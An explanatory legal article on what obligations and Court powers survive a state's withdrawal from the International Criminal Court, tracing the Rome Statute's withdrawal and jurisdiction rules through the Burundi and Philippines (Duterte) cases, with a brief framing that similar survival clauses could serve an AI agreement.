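# What a state still owes after leaving the International Criminal Court, and how AI agreements could write similar rules

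## The Court's rules on joining and leaving

The International Criminal Court is a permanent court in The Hague that tries individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and the crime of aggression. Delegates adopted its founding treaty, the Rome Statute, in Rome on 17 July 1998, and it entered into force on 1 July 2002. A state that has joined the treaty is called a State Party, and there were 125 in January 2025. Any State Party may leave, as Burundi did in 2017 and the Philippines did in 2019.

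After a state leaves the International Criminal Court, its nationals can still stand trial for crimes committed while it was a member, provided the Court took certain steps in time, and the state may still owe the Court money and help. Both follow from a survival clause, a treaty provision that keeps some obligations or powers in force after a party leaves. An international agreement on AI would need a survival clause too, and its drafters would also have to consider the models and chips that a departing state keeps.

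### Persons, not states

The Rome Statute gives the International Criminal Court jurisdiction over "natural persons" only, so the Court cannot try a state (Article 25). The same article leaves the responsibility of states to other rules of international law. Holding office is no defence, even for a serving president (Article 27), and the crimes have no limitation period (Article 29). The Court is meant to supplement national courts, so a case is inadmissible while a state with jurisdiction is genuinely investigating or prosecuting it (Article 17).

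Member states fund the Court and govern it through an Assembly of States Parties. They also make the arrests and collect the evidence, since the Court has no police. Governments decide whether to leave, but the Court tries individuals, sometimes the same people who run those governments, and their trials may depend on the decision.

The Court's judges sit in pre-trial, trial and appeals chambers. The Office of the Prosecutor is a separate organ, as are the Presidency and the Registry, which handles administration. Part of the exit rule depends on this separation.

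### How a case reaches the Court

Article 13 sets out three ways a matter can come before the Court. A State Party may refer a "situation" to the Prosecutor. A situation is a set of events in which crimes appear to have taken place, and the state need not name a suspect. The UN Security Council may also refer a situation under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which covers threats to peace. The Prosecutor may also start an investigation without a referral, based on information from victims, campaign groups, governments or anyone else.

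Under Article 15, a Prosecutor who acts without a referral needs the judges' permission to open an investigation. In a preliminary examination, the Prosecutor first analyses how serious the information is, and may ask for more or hear testimony in The Hague. A Prosecutor who finds a reasonable basis to proceed must then ask a pre-trial chamber to authorise an investigation, and victims may put their views to the judges. The chamber authorises the investigation if it also finds a reasonable basis and the case appears to fall within the Court's jurisdiction. If the chamber refuses, the Prosecutor may ask again with new facts.

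Article 15 sets no deadline for any of these steps. By 2017 the preliminary examination of Colombia had lasted 13 years, according to *A Dissenting Opinion on the ICC and Burundi* (2017), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris.

A referral by a state or by the Security Council needs no such permission, and this matters greatly for a departing state because it affects when the Court starts to exercise its jurisdiction. According to the ICC Appeals Chamber's *Judgment on the appeal of Mr Rodrigo Roa Duterte* (2026), in the case against the former Philippine president, that happens when a referral reaches the Prosecutor or, without a referral, only when the Prosecutor initiates an investigation. A government can write a referral in days, but the preliminary examination that comes before an investigation can take years, and the state may leave before it ends.

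### Which crimes, and from when

When a State Party refers a case or the Prosecutor starts one on their own initiative, Article 12 requires that the crime took place on a State Party's territory or that the accused is a State Party's national. Neither condition applies when the Security Council refers the case.

For a state that joined after 2002, Article 11 also limits the Court to crimes committed after the Statute entered into force for that state. Under Article 126, that date is the first day of the month after the 60th day following the deposit of the state's ratification. The Philippines deposited its ratification on 30 August 2011. The 60th day after that was 29 October, so the Statute entered into force for the Philippines on 1 November 2011. A state's membership period runs from the date the Statute enters into force for it until its exit date, the day its withdrawal takes effect.

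A state outside the treaty can also accept the Court's jurisdiction over particular crimes by filing a declaration with the Registrar (Article 12(3)). The wording does not exclude former members, so a new government could accept jurisdiction again without rejoining.

These rules also mean that leaving protects a state's nationals less than its government may hope. If a soldier from a departed state commits a war crime on the territory of a remaining State Party, the Court still has jurisdiction, because territory alone is enough. Leaving ends the Court's jurisdiction over later crimes whose only link to the Court was the departed state's territory or nationality, unless the Security Council refers them or a state accepts the Court's jurisdiction in a new declaration.

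Crimes committed before a state left raise a harder question, which depends on the difference between having jurisdiction and exercising it. The Court had jurisdiction over a killing in Manila in 2016, for example, because the Philippines was then a State Party. The harder question is whether the Court could still exercise that jurisdiction in 2021, two years after the Philippines left. Article 12(2) allows the Court to exercise its jurisdiction if one or more of the relevant states "are Parties" to the Statute, in the present tense. In the Duterte appeal, the Prosecutor argued that the tense might be a drafting convenience or even an oversight, and that a state's acceptance of jurisdiction at the time of the crime should be enough.

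The five judges of the ICC Appeals Chamber unanimously rejected the Prosecutor's reading. Article 12 had been perhaps the hardest compromise of the negotiation, so they treated its wording as deliberate. They added that a right to withdraw would mean little if the Court could go on exercising jurisdiction indefinitely over a state that had left. As a general rule, the relevant state must therefore be a member when the Court exercises its jurisdiction, and membership at the time of the crime is not enough. The case therefore depends on what the Court had done before the exit date, and Article 127 sets the rule for checking this.

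### Giving notice

A state leaves by sending a written notice of withdrawal to the UN Secretary-General. Under Article 127(1), the withdrawal takes effect one year after the Secretary-General receives the notice, unless the notice names a later date. The state cannot shorten this notice period. It need not give reasons or obtain anyone's consent. Eskauriatza (2025) points out in *An Evaluation of the “Legacy Jurisdiction” of the International Criminal Court* that a state may also leave while the Prosecutor is examining its conduct. Article 127 contains no rule on taking a notice back.

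During the one-year notice period, the state remains a full member. It must keep paying its contributions and cooperating with the Court, which has jurisdiction over new crimes on the state's territory. According to the ICC Appeals Chamber, one purpose of the notice period is to stop a government from leaving as soon as it learns that the Court is examining alleged crimes.

A state can leave without the usual waiting period in only one case. If seven-eighths of the States Parties accept certain kinds of amendment to the Statute, a state that has not accepted the amendment may leave with immediate effect by giving notice within a year of the amendment's entry into force (Article 121(6)). The survival clause, Article 127(2), still applies to that state.

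### What survives the exit

Article 127(2) has three parts, which cover obligations a withdrawing state has already incurred, cooperation with proceedings already under way, and matters already before the Court.

**Obligations already incurred.** A state that leaves is still bound by obligations that arose under the Statute while it was a party, expressly including financial ones. Each State Party pays a contribution on a scale adapted from the one for the UN's regular budget (Article 117), and a state that leaves still owes any unpaid contributions. The Statute has no rule for dividing up the contribution for the year in which a state leaves. A state two years behind on payments loses its vote in the Assembly (Article 112(8)), but this penalty has no effect on a state that has left, because it no longer has a vote.

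It is much less clear which obligations other than debts have "arisen" by the exit date. A request to arrest a named suspect seems to create one if the government received it while the state was a member. But every State Party also has a general duty to cooperate from its first day of membership (Article 86). If that duty counts as one that arose during membership, and so survives in full, the rest of the paragraph adds almost nothing. The judges who authorised the Burundi investigation in 2017 wrote, in a passage the ICC Appeals Chamber later quoted, that the relationship between the two sentences "may be construed in different ways". They decided the request without choosing an interpretation.

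**Cooperation with proceedings already under way.** Leaving does not affect a state's cooperation with "criminal investigations and proceedings" that began before the exit date and with which the state had a duty to cooperate. Cooperation here means the help described in Part 9 of the Statute, such as surrendering suspects and supplying evidence. The rule depends on when the investigation or proceeding began, not on when the Court sends a request. This suggests that the state must also answer requests sent after it leaves, although the text does not expressly settle the point.

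The Statute treats a preliminary examination as the stage before an investigation, and Eskauriatza thinks it unlikely that one counts as a "criminal investigation". If that is right, a state that leaves while the Prosecutor is still conducting a preliminary examination may owe no cooperation under this part of the rule.

**Business already before the Court.** A state's withdrawal must not prejudice the continued consideration of "any matter which was already under consideration by the Court" before the withdrawal took effect. This part of the rule protects the Court's power to carry on, whether or not the state helps. It is also the most vaguely worded part. The Statute does not define "matter", which is not one of the usual terms for the Court's work, such as "situation", "investigation" or "case". The Statute has six equally authentic language versions, and Duterte's lawyers argued that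 the French version, which uses *affaires*, is narrower than the English.

The meaning of "the Court" is also unclear. It can mean the whole institution, including the Prosecutor, or only the judges. A post on Opinio Juris argued that it means the judges. It can only mean the judges elsewhere in the Statute, where the Prosecutor seeks a ruling "from the Court" and where "the Court" must be convinced of an accused's guilt. The best evidence is Article 95, which also uses the phrase "under consideration by the Court", there for challenges to admissibility, which only judges decide. On this reading, a preliminary examination would not count as a matter under consideration until the Prosecutor had asked a chamber for authorisation. The same post quotes Alex Whiting, who takes the opposing view that "the Court" in the Statute means the entire institution. A majority of the Appeals Chamber later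 decided, in April 2026, that a preliminary examination can be a matter under consideration.

However "matter" is defined, the cut-off is the date the state leaves, not the date it gives notice. The Prosecutor can therefore open a preliminary examination between those dates, which Eskauriatza considers a great deal of power for one official. The rule protecting pending matters is also broader than the duty to cooperate, which covers only "criminal investigations and proceedings", so a case may lawfully continue against a state's nationals even when the state has no clear duty to help with it.

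### The default rule in the law of treaties

Many treaties have no clause like Article 127(2). Unless the treaty provides otherwise or the parties agree otherwise, the default rules are in Article 70 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 treaty that codifies how states make, interpret and end treaties. The end of a treaty releases the parties from any obligation to perform it further, but under Article 70(1)(b) it does not affect "any right, obligation or legal situation of the parties" already created by carrying out the treaty. Article 70(2) applies both rules to a state that withdraws from a multilateral treaty, from the date its withdrawal takes effect.

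Under the default rule, a state that leaves would still owe its unpaid contributions, but it is doubtful how much else the rule would preserve. A criminal case against an individual is not obviously a right or legal situation "of the parties", which are states. The pre-trial chamber that authorised the Philippines investigation in 2021 did cite the general law of treaties to support its jurisdiction over crimes committed before the country left, but Eskauriatza criticises the Court for giving little reasoning for its position.

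The default rule leaves a clearer gap on cooperation. It ends a departing state's duty to keep performing the treaty, and handing over evidence after withdrawal seems to be further performance. Article 127(2) preserves the duty to cooperate with investigations that began before the withdrawal took effect. It also expressly protects the Court's work on matters it was already considering. Under a treaty without such a clause, both points would be open to dispute.

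### How the exit rule came apart from jurisdiction

Article 127 is among the Statute's final clauses, more than a hundred articles after the rules on jurisdiction. Duterte's lawyers cited this placement to argue that a provision on how states leave has nothing to do with the conditions in Article 12, but an early draft suggests the two are connected.

In 1994 the International Law Commission, the UN body of legal experts that prepares draft treaties, produced a draft statute for an international criminal court. By joining, a state would have accepted the court's jurisdiction only over genocide. For other crimes, it would have had to lodge a separate declaration naming those for which it accepted jurisdiction, and it could have limited the declaration to a fixed period. The Commission called this "opting in". Some of its members wanted the court to have jurisdiction by default, with any state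 that refused it having to declare so publicly.

Draft Article 22 covered how states could give and withdraw this acceptance. A state could not withdraw a fixed-term declaration early, but it could withdraw an open-ended one by giving the Registrar six months' notice. The paragraph ended, "Withdrawal does not affect proceedings already commenced under this Statute."

The ICC Appeals Chamber relied on this draft as confirmation that withdrawal and jurisdiction are linked. The draft is good but imperfect evidence for this, because its rule covered withdrawing an acceptance of jurisdiction, and a state that used it would have remained a party to the treaty. The International Law Commission wrote nothing about leaving the treaty itself because it did not normally draft final clauses. Its list of issues for a covering treaty included entry into force and the settlement of disputes, but not withdrawal.

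The final Statute dropped the separate declaration. Under Article 12(1), a state accepts the Court's jurisdiction by joining, so one exit rule covers both leaving the treaty and withdrawing acceptance. That rule extends the 1994 text's notice period from six months to a year, and it protects any matter under consideration rather than only "proceedings already commenced". The drafting record may not show whether the drafters chose the broader wording to cover the Prosecutor's early work. Opinio Juris reports Amnesty International's view that the preparatory papers do not clarify the issue.

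### Dates for five states

The table applies these rules to the five states whose notices have tested them. The exit date is the first day outside the treaty, so the last day of Philippine membership was 16 March 2019. The charges in the Duterte arrest warrant end on the same day. An error of one day can change whether a crime appears to fall within the period of membership, and sources do make such errors. Opinio Juris has Burundi leaving on 28 October 2017, while the ICC Appeals Chamber gives 27 October. For South Africa, Gambia and Hungary, whose notices raise the question of cancellation, the last column shows when the exit was due.

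| State | Statute in force for the state | Notice received | Exit date under Article 127(1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burundi | 1 December 2004 | 27 October 2016 | 27 October 2017 |
| Philippines | 1 November 2011 | 17 March 2018 | 17 March 2019 |
| South Africa | 1 July 2002 | 19 October 2016 | 19 October 2017 (due) |
| Gambia | 1 September 2002 | 10 November 2016 | 10 November 2017 (due) |
| Hungary | 1 July 2002 | 2 June 2025 | 2 June 2026 (due) |

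## Opening an investigation before the exit date: Burundi

Burundi was the first state to leave the Court. Its withdrawal took effect on 27 October 2017, two days after three judges had secretly authorised an investigation into crimes committed there. Because the authorisation came before the exit date, Burundi still had to cooperate with the investigation after leaving. The timing also let the judges avoid the harder question of what the Court may do when a state leaves before an investigation is authorised.

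### From the protests to the notice

On 25 April 2015 Burundi's ruling party nominated President Pierre Nkurunziza for a third term. The constitution allowed only two, but some in the party argued that his first election, by parliament in 2005, did not count. Protests began the next day in the capital, Bujumbura. The ICC's *Decision Pursuant to Article 15 of the Rome Statute on the Authorization* (2017) summarises evidence that police shot at demonstrators from the start. On 13 May members of the security forces attempted a coup, which failed within two days. Security forces then cordoned off and searched parts of Bujumbura with help from the Imbonerakure, the ruling party's youth wing. The judges found a reasonable basis to believe that members of both groups had murdered, tortured and raped civilians, and that some of the crimes continued into 2017. The Globe Post (2017) reported that the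 judges cited estimates of at least 1,200 dead and 413,490 displaced, although other counts of the dead ranged from 500 to 2,000.

The Prosecutor, Fatou Bensouda, announced a preliminary examination on 25 April 2016. Burundi's cabinet adopted a withdrawal bill on 6 October, and parliament passed it six days later. The National Assembly voted 94 to 2 in favour, with 14 abstentions, and the Senate voted unanimously. The UN Secretary-General received the notice of withdrawal on 27 October 2016.

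### Burundi's reasons for leaving

Vandeginste recounts in *The ICC Burexit* that the justice minister told the National Assembly it had to pass the withdrawal bill to preserve the country's independence. The first vice-president, Gaston Sindimwo, said that Burundi needed to leave to be really free. The government believed that Western states wanted to remove it and that the preliminary examination was part of the plan.

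Burundi's government could point to considerable outside pressure. The European Union, the United States and Switzerland had imposed sanctions on individuals, and the EU had also restricted aid. Shortly before parliament voted, the UN Human Rights Council had adopted a resolution on Burundi that the government considered totally unacceptable. Distrust of the Court was also common elsewhere in Africa. The African Union had grown more critical of the Court after it indicted Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, in 2009, and some African governments regarded the Court as a neo-colonial instrument.

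The government also had its own account of the violence. It had declared the protests illegal, survived a coup attempt and faced armed opposition groups. The three commissions of inquiry it set up largely blamed the opposition and treated the security forces' operations as legitimate counter-insurgency. By this account, Burundi was already dealing with the events, so the ICC, which is meant only to supplement national courts, had no reason to step in.

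The judges examined the commissions' work and rejected that conclusion. The commission on the violence of December 2015 had not considered forensic examinations to establish how people died, and the authorities had not accepted an offer to help with them. The commission reported finding no torture but did not explain what it had investigated. The judges concluded that Burundi had remained inactive on the cases the Court was likely to pursue.

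Vandeginste doubts that the government left mainly to escape an investigation, because a state can obstruct the Court while still a member. Kenya had done so, and in December 2014 the Prosecutor withdrew the charges against its president, Uhuru Kenyatta, for lack of evidence. But a year before the exit date, Vandeginste also noted that Burundi might be gambling that the Prosecutor would fail to get an investigation authorised in time.

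### The sealed request

On 17 August 2017 Bensouda told the Court's President that she intended to request an investigation, and the Presidency assigned the matter to three judges six days later. The judges' decision dates her request 5 September, while the public version of the ICC Office of the Prosecutor's *Request for authorisation of an investigation pursuant to article 15* (2017) gives 6 September. Bensouda filed the request under seal, so that only her office and the judges could see it. Earlier Prosecutors' requests had been public, with confidential annexes.

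Her reason for secrecy was the danger to witnesses. She told the judges that the government had sought out people in Burundi and abroad who might implicate it in the crimes, and she reported a concern that its agents had infiltrated refugee camps. The preliminary examination was already public, but she expected the real prospect of an investigation to increase the risk. Secrecy would give her staff time to prepare protection. Burundi could not have shortened its notice period even if it had known, so secrecy was not needed to meet the deadline.

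The judges agreed to the secrecy but rejected two of the Prosecutor's arguments. She had argued that the Court could not take meaningful steps to protect witnesses until it had authorised an investigation, but the judges said it could do so during a preliminary examination. She had also argued that the rules let her decide whether to notify victims, who normally have a right to put their views to the judges. The judges held that the final decision was theirs, because secrecy would deprive victims of that opportunity.

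The judges relied on what victims had already sent the Prosecutor rather than on new submissions. Those earlier communications overwhelmingly favoured an investigation. Lawyers and campaign groups had passed on more than 2,000 mandates from victims and their families, according to SOS-Torture/Burundi's *Bulletin de Justice N 86 Octobre 2025* (2025).

Burundi had no right to take part at this stage. Under Article 18, the Prosecutor must notify states once an investigation begins, so that a state with jurisdiction can ask to handle the cases itself. The judges let her delay the notice by ten working days to put protection in place, and stressed that the delay did not reduce Burundi's rights. She opened the investigation on 25 October, the day they authorised it, according to her statement as reprinted by Réseau Multipol (2017). Counted in weekdays, the delay ended on 8 November. The Court published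 the decision the next day, almost two weeks after Burundi had left the treaty.

### What the judges decided

The judges dealt separately with the Court's jurisdiction over crimes committed before the exit date and with what Burundi would owe afterwards.

A state remains a member of the Court throughout its notice period. The judges reasoned that a state that ratifies the Statute therefore accepts the Court's jurisdiction over crimes committed on its territory or by its nationals until at least a year after it gives any notice of withdrawal. They held that withdrawal does not affect this acceptance. The Court thus kept jurisdiction over crimes committed up to and including 26 October 2017, and its power to investigate and prosecute them was "not subject to any time limit" (paragraph 24).

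Read literally, paragraph 24 of the Burundi decision would allow a Prosecutor to open a first investigation decades after a state had left. The judges did not need to go so far, because Burundi was still a member when they ruled. In a footnote, they cited the rule that the Court's crimes have no limitation period, but that rule concerns only the time since a crime, not whether the state is still a member. They did not discuss the present tense of Article 12(2). The ICC Appeals Chamber ruled on that wording in 2026, which makes paragraph 24 weak authority for an investigation opened after an exit.

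The judges considered the duty to cooperate under Article 127(2), the survival clause. Whether a former member has to help with an investigation that began after it left depends on how the clause's two sentences are read together.

The judges left this question open because they had authorised the investigation on 25 October. It had clearly begun before 27 October, so Burundi had to cooperate on either reading. They held that this duty would last as long as the investigation and would cover any resulting proceedings. They also did not have to decide whether a preliminary examination alone is a "matter under consideration", since the Prosecutor's work had already moved beyond that stage.

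### Which crimes the investigation covers

The authorised investigation covers crimes committed in Burundi, or by its nationals abroad, between 26 April 2015, when the protests began, and 26 October 2017, Burundi's last full day as a member. Bensouda had asked to investigate crimes against humanity, which require a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. She had found the fighting with armed groups too limited to count as an armed conflict, but the judges allowed her to investigate war crimes or genocide as well if she found evidence of them.

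The judges also allowed the investigation to extend somewhat beyond the period at both ends. The Prosecutor may include crimes from before 26 April 2015 if they were part of the same attack on civilians. For example, the judges had seen evidence of enforced disappearances from 17 April.

She may also investigate crimes of a "continuous nature" even if they continue after 26 October 2017. Unlawful imprisonment is one example, because it lasts as long as the victim is held. If agents seized someone in September 2017 and still held that person a year later, the investigation could cover the whole period. A killing is complete when the victim dies, so a separate killing in November 2017 would fall outside this extension.

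Among crimes after the exit date, the decision mentions only those that continue from before it. Some summaries use broader wording. The ICC's own web page on Burundi refers to "continuous or related crimes", and the Coalition for the ICC, a network of campaign groups, describes later crimes as eligible if they are related to earlier ones. The decision's narrower wording is safer to rely on, because Burundi's acceptance of jurisdiction ended with its membership.

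### The debate before publication

While the decision was secret, lawyers debated whether the Court had missed its chance to open an investigation. The last public report on the preliminary examination, in November 2016, had placed it in the second of four phases, so few expected a request. When Burundi left, the Court's spokesman, Fadi El Abdallah, said without explaining why that the withdrawal did not affect jurisdiction over crimes committed while Burundi was a member.

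Amnesty International had already made the case for that view before the exit date. In *Burundi*, written with its international justice team, Janssens argued that nothing in the Statute ends jurisdiction that already exists. Janssens counted a preliminary examination as "any matter", so the Prosecutor could finish one after a state left and then ask for an investigation. Any other reading, Janssens argued, would reward governments for leaving to escape the Court. Janssens also thought the Prosecutor should not be expected to rush her assessment because a state had set a deadline.

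Kevin Jon Heller, who wrote the Opinio Juris post on the meaning of "the Court", concluded the opposite. On his reading, only matters before the judges survive an exit, and no request had reached them, so the Court had lost jurisdiction over everything that happened in Burundi. Heller also thought the broader reading made withdrawal almost meaningless. Under the Prosecutor's own policy, a preliminary examination formally begins with the second phase, which includes analysing open sources, so an investigator could preserve the Court's jurisdiction over a state forever by downloading a campaign group's report. This is a fair objection to letting any examination count, however slight, but it has less force for Burundi, where the Prosecutor had announced the examination six months before the government gave notice of withdrawal.

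In *The ICC Post-Withdrawal Jurisdiction on Burundi*, Manirakiza largely agreed with Heller. Manirakiza compared a state under preliminary examination to a person the police are interested in but have not charged. Such a state has no case to answer and owes the Prosecutor nothing. Manirakiza added that this would have been different if a request had already been before the judges, even if they had not yet ruled on it.

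Vasiliev made a more precise argument in *Piecing the Withdrawal Puzzle*, accepting that the Court still had jurisdiction over crimes committed before the state left, but calling that jurisdiction dormant. The Prosecutor could not activate it, Vasiliev argued, by opening an investigation after the state had left. Vasiliev reasoned that a preliminary examination might continue but could not become an investigation, because the Prosecutor's examination and the judges' review of a request to investigate were two different "matters".

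The last point is the weakest part of the argument. A preliminary examination is meant to decide whether to seek an investigation, so it would be odd to protect an examination that could not lead to one. But Vasiliev also considered a possibility that few others did, that the Prosecutor might have filed a request confidentially. Vasiliev wrote that the judges could then still rule on it after Burundi left.

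The other language versions of the Statute gave no clear answer. CILJ's *The Impact of Burundi's Withdrawal upon the Burundi Situation*, a post on a law journal's blog, noted that the French version seems to limit "matter" to cases, which would exclude a preliminary examination. The Chinese version seems narrower still, because its word for "under consideration" (审理) suggests proceedings before judges. Vandeginste drew the opposite conclusion from a different word in the French version, which uses *examen* for "consideration". A preliminary examination is an *examen préliminaire*, so opening one might be enough.

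The CILJ post also raised a practical objection to rushing to open an investigation before a state leaves. The Prosecutor has a limited budget, so prioritizing that state delays work on others. But if a preliminary examination alone does not keep a matter open after the state leaves, the Court could lose the whole case by waiting.

### What the two days decided

The judges took 50 days to decide the request. If they had taken 52 or more, Burundi would already have left, but the Court could probably still have investigated because the request had been pending since early September. Vasiliev and Manirakiza both accepted that a pending request was enough, and on Heller's reading, too, the request only had to be made before the exit date.

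If the judges had authorised the investigation after Burundi left, its duty to cooperate would have been much less certain. The ICC Office of the Prosecutor had prepared an argument that Burundi would still have to cooperate, because Article 127(2) refers to "investigations and proceedings" and the request for authorisation had itself started proceedings. Vasiliev thought Burundi would not have to cooperate, because the investigation would have begun only when the judges authorised it.

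A remark elsewhere in the decision supports Vasiliev. While discussing witness protection, the judges observed that States Parties have no duty to cooperate before an investigation begins. If so, Burundi would have had no such duty while the request was pending, and the survival clause, which preserves only existing duties to cooperate, would have had nothing to preserve.

The Court's power to continue therefore depended mostly on the date of the request, while Burundi's duty to help depended on the date of the authorisation. A Prosecutor controls only the date of the request. To secure both the power and the duty, the Prosecutor must file early enough for the judges to ask questions and still rule before the exit date. In Burundi's case, the judges ordered further information ten days after receiving the request, and the Prosecutor took another ten days to provide it.

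### The investigation since 2017

Burundi's authorities maintained that the Court could no longer open investigations against the country, according to IOL's *ICC to probe politically motivated crimes in Burundi*, and the government refused to cooperate. On 11 November 2017, people marched against the investigation. Burundi AGnews' *Burundi : 2 Millions de Barundi contre l'enquête illégale de la CPI* (2017), a partisan account, put the turnout at two million and called the investigation illegal and neo-colonial. The judges had authorised the investigation while Burundi was still a member, so the objection that it came too late is wrong.

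The investigation remains open, but it has produced no public arrest warrants, arrests or trials. The ICC's *Report on the activities of the International Criminal Court* (2025), which covers the year to mid-September 2025, lists no judicial developments for Burundi and says the Prosecutor's office was still gathering information without the government's help. GICJ's *Resilient Justice* (2026) includes Burundi among the 12 situations the Prosecutor was investigating at the end of 2025. The Court's 2025 report to the United Nations lists warrants that judges issued or unsealed in the Afghanistan, Libya, Philippines, Ukraine and Palestine situations, but none for Burundi. Judges may have issued warrants under seal, since the Court's public reports leave out confidential pre-trial work.

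## Which matters stay open after exit: the Philippines

Judges authorised the Burundi investigation two days before Burundi's exit took effect, but they authorised the Philippines investigation almost 30 months after the Philippines had left. The Burundi case had not tested whether the Court could authorise an investigation after a state's exit. Before the Philippines left, the Court had begun only a preliminary examination. In April 2026 the Court's appeals judges held, by four votes to one, that this was enough. They also agreed unanimously on a rule that limits what the Court can do after a state has left.

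### From the announcement to the authorisation

Rodrigo Duterte said during his campaign for president of the Philippines that he would order the police and military to find drug dealers and users and kill them. After he took office in 2016, police officers, drug enforcement agents and vigilantes allegedly killed thousands of people in what became known as the war on drugs. Eskauriatza cites human rights organisations' estimates of as many as 30,000 victims.

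On 8 February 2018 Fatou Bensouda, the Prosecutor who had handled Burundi, announced a preliminary examination. She said that some of the deaths had reportedly occurred in clashes between or within gangs, but that many reports alleged unlawful killings by police. Duterte responded by declaring that the Philippines would leave the Court. The UN Secretary-General received the notice of withdrawal on 17 March 2018, 37 days after Bensouda's announcement, and the country left on 17 March 2019.

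Bensouda had 402 days between opening the examination and the exit date, but she did not request an investigation until 24 May 2021, 26 months after the exit. A pre-trial chamber granted the request on 15 September 2021. The investigation covers alleged crimes in the anti-drug campaign from 1 November 2011 to 16 March 2019, the country's entire membership period.

It is unclear why Bensouda waited when she had rushed to meet the deadline in the Burundi case. Eskauriatza suggests that she may have procrastinated, had other priorities, or been reassured by the Burundi decision. The judges wrote in that decision that the Court's power over crimes committed while a state was a member had no time limit, and Bensouda cited the passage in her request.

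The judges who authorised the investigation relied on it too. The ICC's *Judgment on the appeal of the Republic of the Philippines* (2023) reproduces their one-paragraph reasoning, which gives two justifications. The first is that the Philippines was a party when the alleged crimes took place. The second is that no time limit applied, "particularly since" the preliminary examination had started before the exit. The judges did not say which of the two they considered necessary. If membership at the time of the crime is enough, a Prosecutor can start work on a former member at any time, but if the examination is what counts, the Prosecutor must have started before the state left.

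### The 2023 appeal

A state can ask the Prosecutor to defer to its own investigation of the crimes. The Philippines did so in November 2021, and the Prosecutor suspended the investigation. Karim Khan, who had succeeded Bensouda, was dissatisfied with the national proceedings and asked the judges in June 2022 to let him resume. In its written reply that September, the government challenged the Court's jurisdiction on several grounds, including national sovereignty, but did not mention the withdrawal. The judges let Khan resume on 26 January 2023. In its appeal brief that March, four years after leaving, the government argued that the withdrawal had ended the Court's power to act.

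The appeals judges rejected the appeal on 18 July 2023 by three votes to two, without deciding that point. The majority, Judges Piotr Hofmański, Luz del Carmen Ibáñez Carranza and Solomy Balungi Bossa, held that the decision under appeal was not a ruling on jurisdiction because it only repeated the lower chamber's 2021 findings. They added that nobody had properly argued the effect of the withdrawal before that chamber. Opinio Juris' *ICC Appeal Judgment on the Philippines* (2023) explains that the majority saw an appeal as a way to correct the earlier proceedings, so a new issue could not be raised there.

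Ochoa writes in *A Not So Clean Break* that the majority also treated the government's request to defer the investigation as "implicit acceptance" of jurisdiction. The summary read out in court (ICC, *Appeals Judgment*, 2023) contains no such finding, so the ruling is poor authority for the idea that a former member accepts jurisdiction by asking for a deferral.

The two dissenters were Marc Perrin de Brichambaut, who presided, and Gocha Lordkipanidze. They thought a court should settle a challenge to its jurisdiction at the first opportunity. They also pointed out that the Philippines had no right to take part when the judges authorised the investigation in 2021, so it could hardly have raised the issue then. On the merits, they would have found for the government and told the pre-trial chamber to end all proceedings. Instead, the investigation continued for nearly three more years before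 the appeals judges decided the jurisdictional question.

### Duterte's challenge

The question arose again after the Philippine authorities arrested Duterte and surrendered him to the Court in March 2025. Duterte's lawyers challenged the Court's jurisdiction on 1 May under Article 19, which allows an accused person to do so directly. A pre-trial chamber rejected the challenge on 23 October 2025.

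The judges agreed with the 2023 dissent that, as a general rule, the Court cannot exercise its jurisdiction if the state has already left when the Prosecutor opens an investigation. But they treated Article 127(2), the survival clause, as a special rule for withdrawals. In their view, a preliminary examination was a "matter under consideration", so the Court kept jurisdiction over whatever the Prosecutor was examining when the Philippines left.

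Duterte's lawyers appealed on four grounds, and the appeals judges ruled on 22 April 2026. Ibáñez Carranza and Bossa, who had been in the 2023 majority, sat again, as did Lordkipanidze. Tomoko Akane and Erdenebalsuren Damdin were new to the question.

| Question | Answer | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Must the state be a party when the Court exercises its jurisdiction? | Yes, but Article 127(2) preserves the Court's power over matters already under consideration | 5–0 |
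| Can a preliminary examination be a "matter under consideration"? | Yes | 4–1, Lordkipanidze dissenting |
| Does "the Court" in Article 127(2) include the Prosecutor? | Yes | 4–0, Lordkipanidze not deciding |
| Does the treaty's purpose support this reading? | Yes | 4–0, Lordkipanidze not deciding |

### Membership when the Court acts

The defence regarded its first ground as the main one. The pre-trial chamber had called Article 127(2) *lex specialis*, a specific rule that takes priority over a general one. Duterte's lawyers argued that this principle applies only when two rules on the same subject conflict, or when the drafters meant one to exclude the other. They saw no conflict here, because Article 12 sets conditions for opening an investigation, while Article 127(2) allows an investigation that is already open to continue after a state leaves. On their reading, both rules could apply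 in full, and the Court would have no power over Duterte because the Philippines had left before the investigation opened.

All five judges agreed with the defence that Article 12 requires the state to be a party when the Court exercises its jurisdiction. But they rejected this ground of appeal because they read Article 12 together with Article 127(2), which preserves the Court's power over matters already under consideration. They declined to decide whether Article 127(2) was *lex specialis* (a specific rule that prevails over a general one), calling this a theoretical question that could not affect the result.

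The judges said that, without a referral, the Court begins to exercise its jurisdiction when the Prosecutor initiates an investigation. In the Philippines that happened in 2021, when the country was no longer a party. Article 127(2) must therefore work as an exception to the general rule that the state has to be a party at that point. The judges avoided calling it an exception, which leaves a gap in their reasoning.

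The Prosecutor had argued that the word "investigation" in Article 13 could include the preliminary examination. On that reading, the Court had begun exercising its jurisdiction in February 2018, while the Philippines was still a member, and no exception was needed. The defence replied that this contradicted the Prosecutor's own practice. The judges did not adopt the argument, so the case depended on whether a preliminary examination falls within the exception.

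### Whether a preliminary examination is a "matter"

Four judges held that it can. The pre-trial chamber had started from dictionary definitions of "matter", and the defence complained that this reduced the word to a mere "concern" or "thought". The majority replied that the chamber had also relied on the word "any" before "matter", the drafting history and the other language versions.

The defence proposed that where one of those language versions has a broad term and another a narrow one, the court should adopt the narrow meaning. The majority found no legal basis for this. Under Article 33 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a court that cannot otherwise resolve such a difference must choose the meaning that best reconciles the texts, given the treaty's purpose. The majority thought this rule favoured the broad reading.

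The defence also argued that a preliminary examination has no real legal status, because the Prosecutor may open one into any situation and need not make it public. The majority answered that Article 15 uses the term and attaches powers and duties to it. For example, taking testimony may involve a pre-trial chamber, and a Prosecutor who finds no reasonable basis for an investigation must tell the people who supplied the information.

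The defence argued that even if an examination could continue after the exit, opening an investigation would be a separate matter. Vasiliev had made the same argument about Burundi. The majority rejected it because the two steps belong to one procedure. The Prosecutor cannot request an investigation without first examining the information, and the judges base their decision on the Prosecutor's conclusions.

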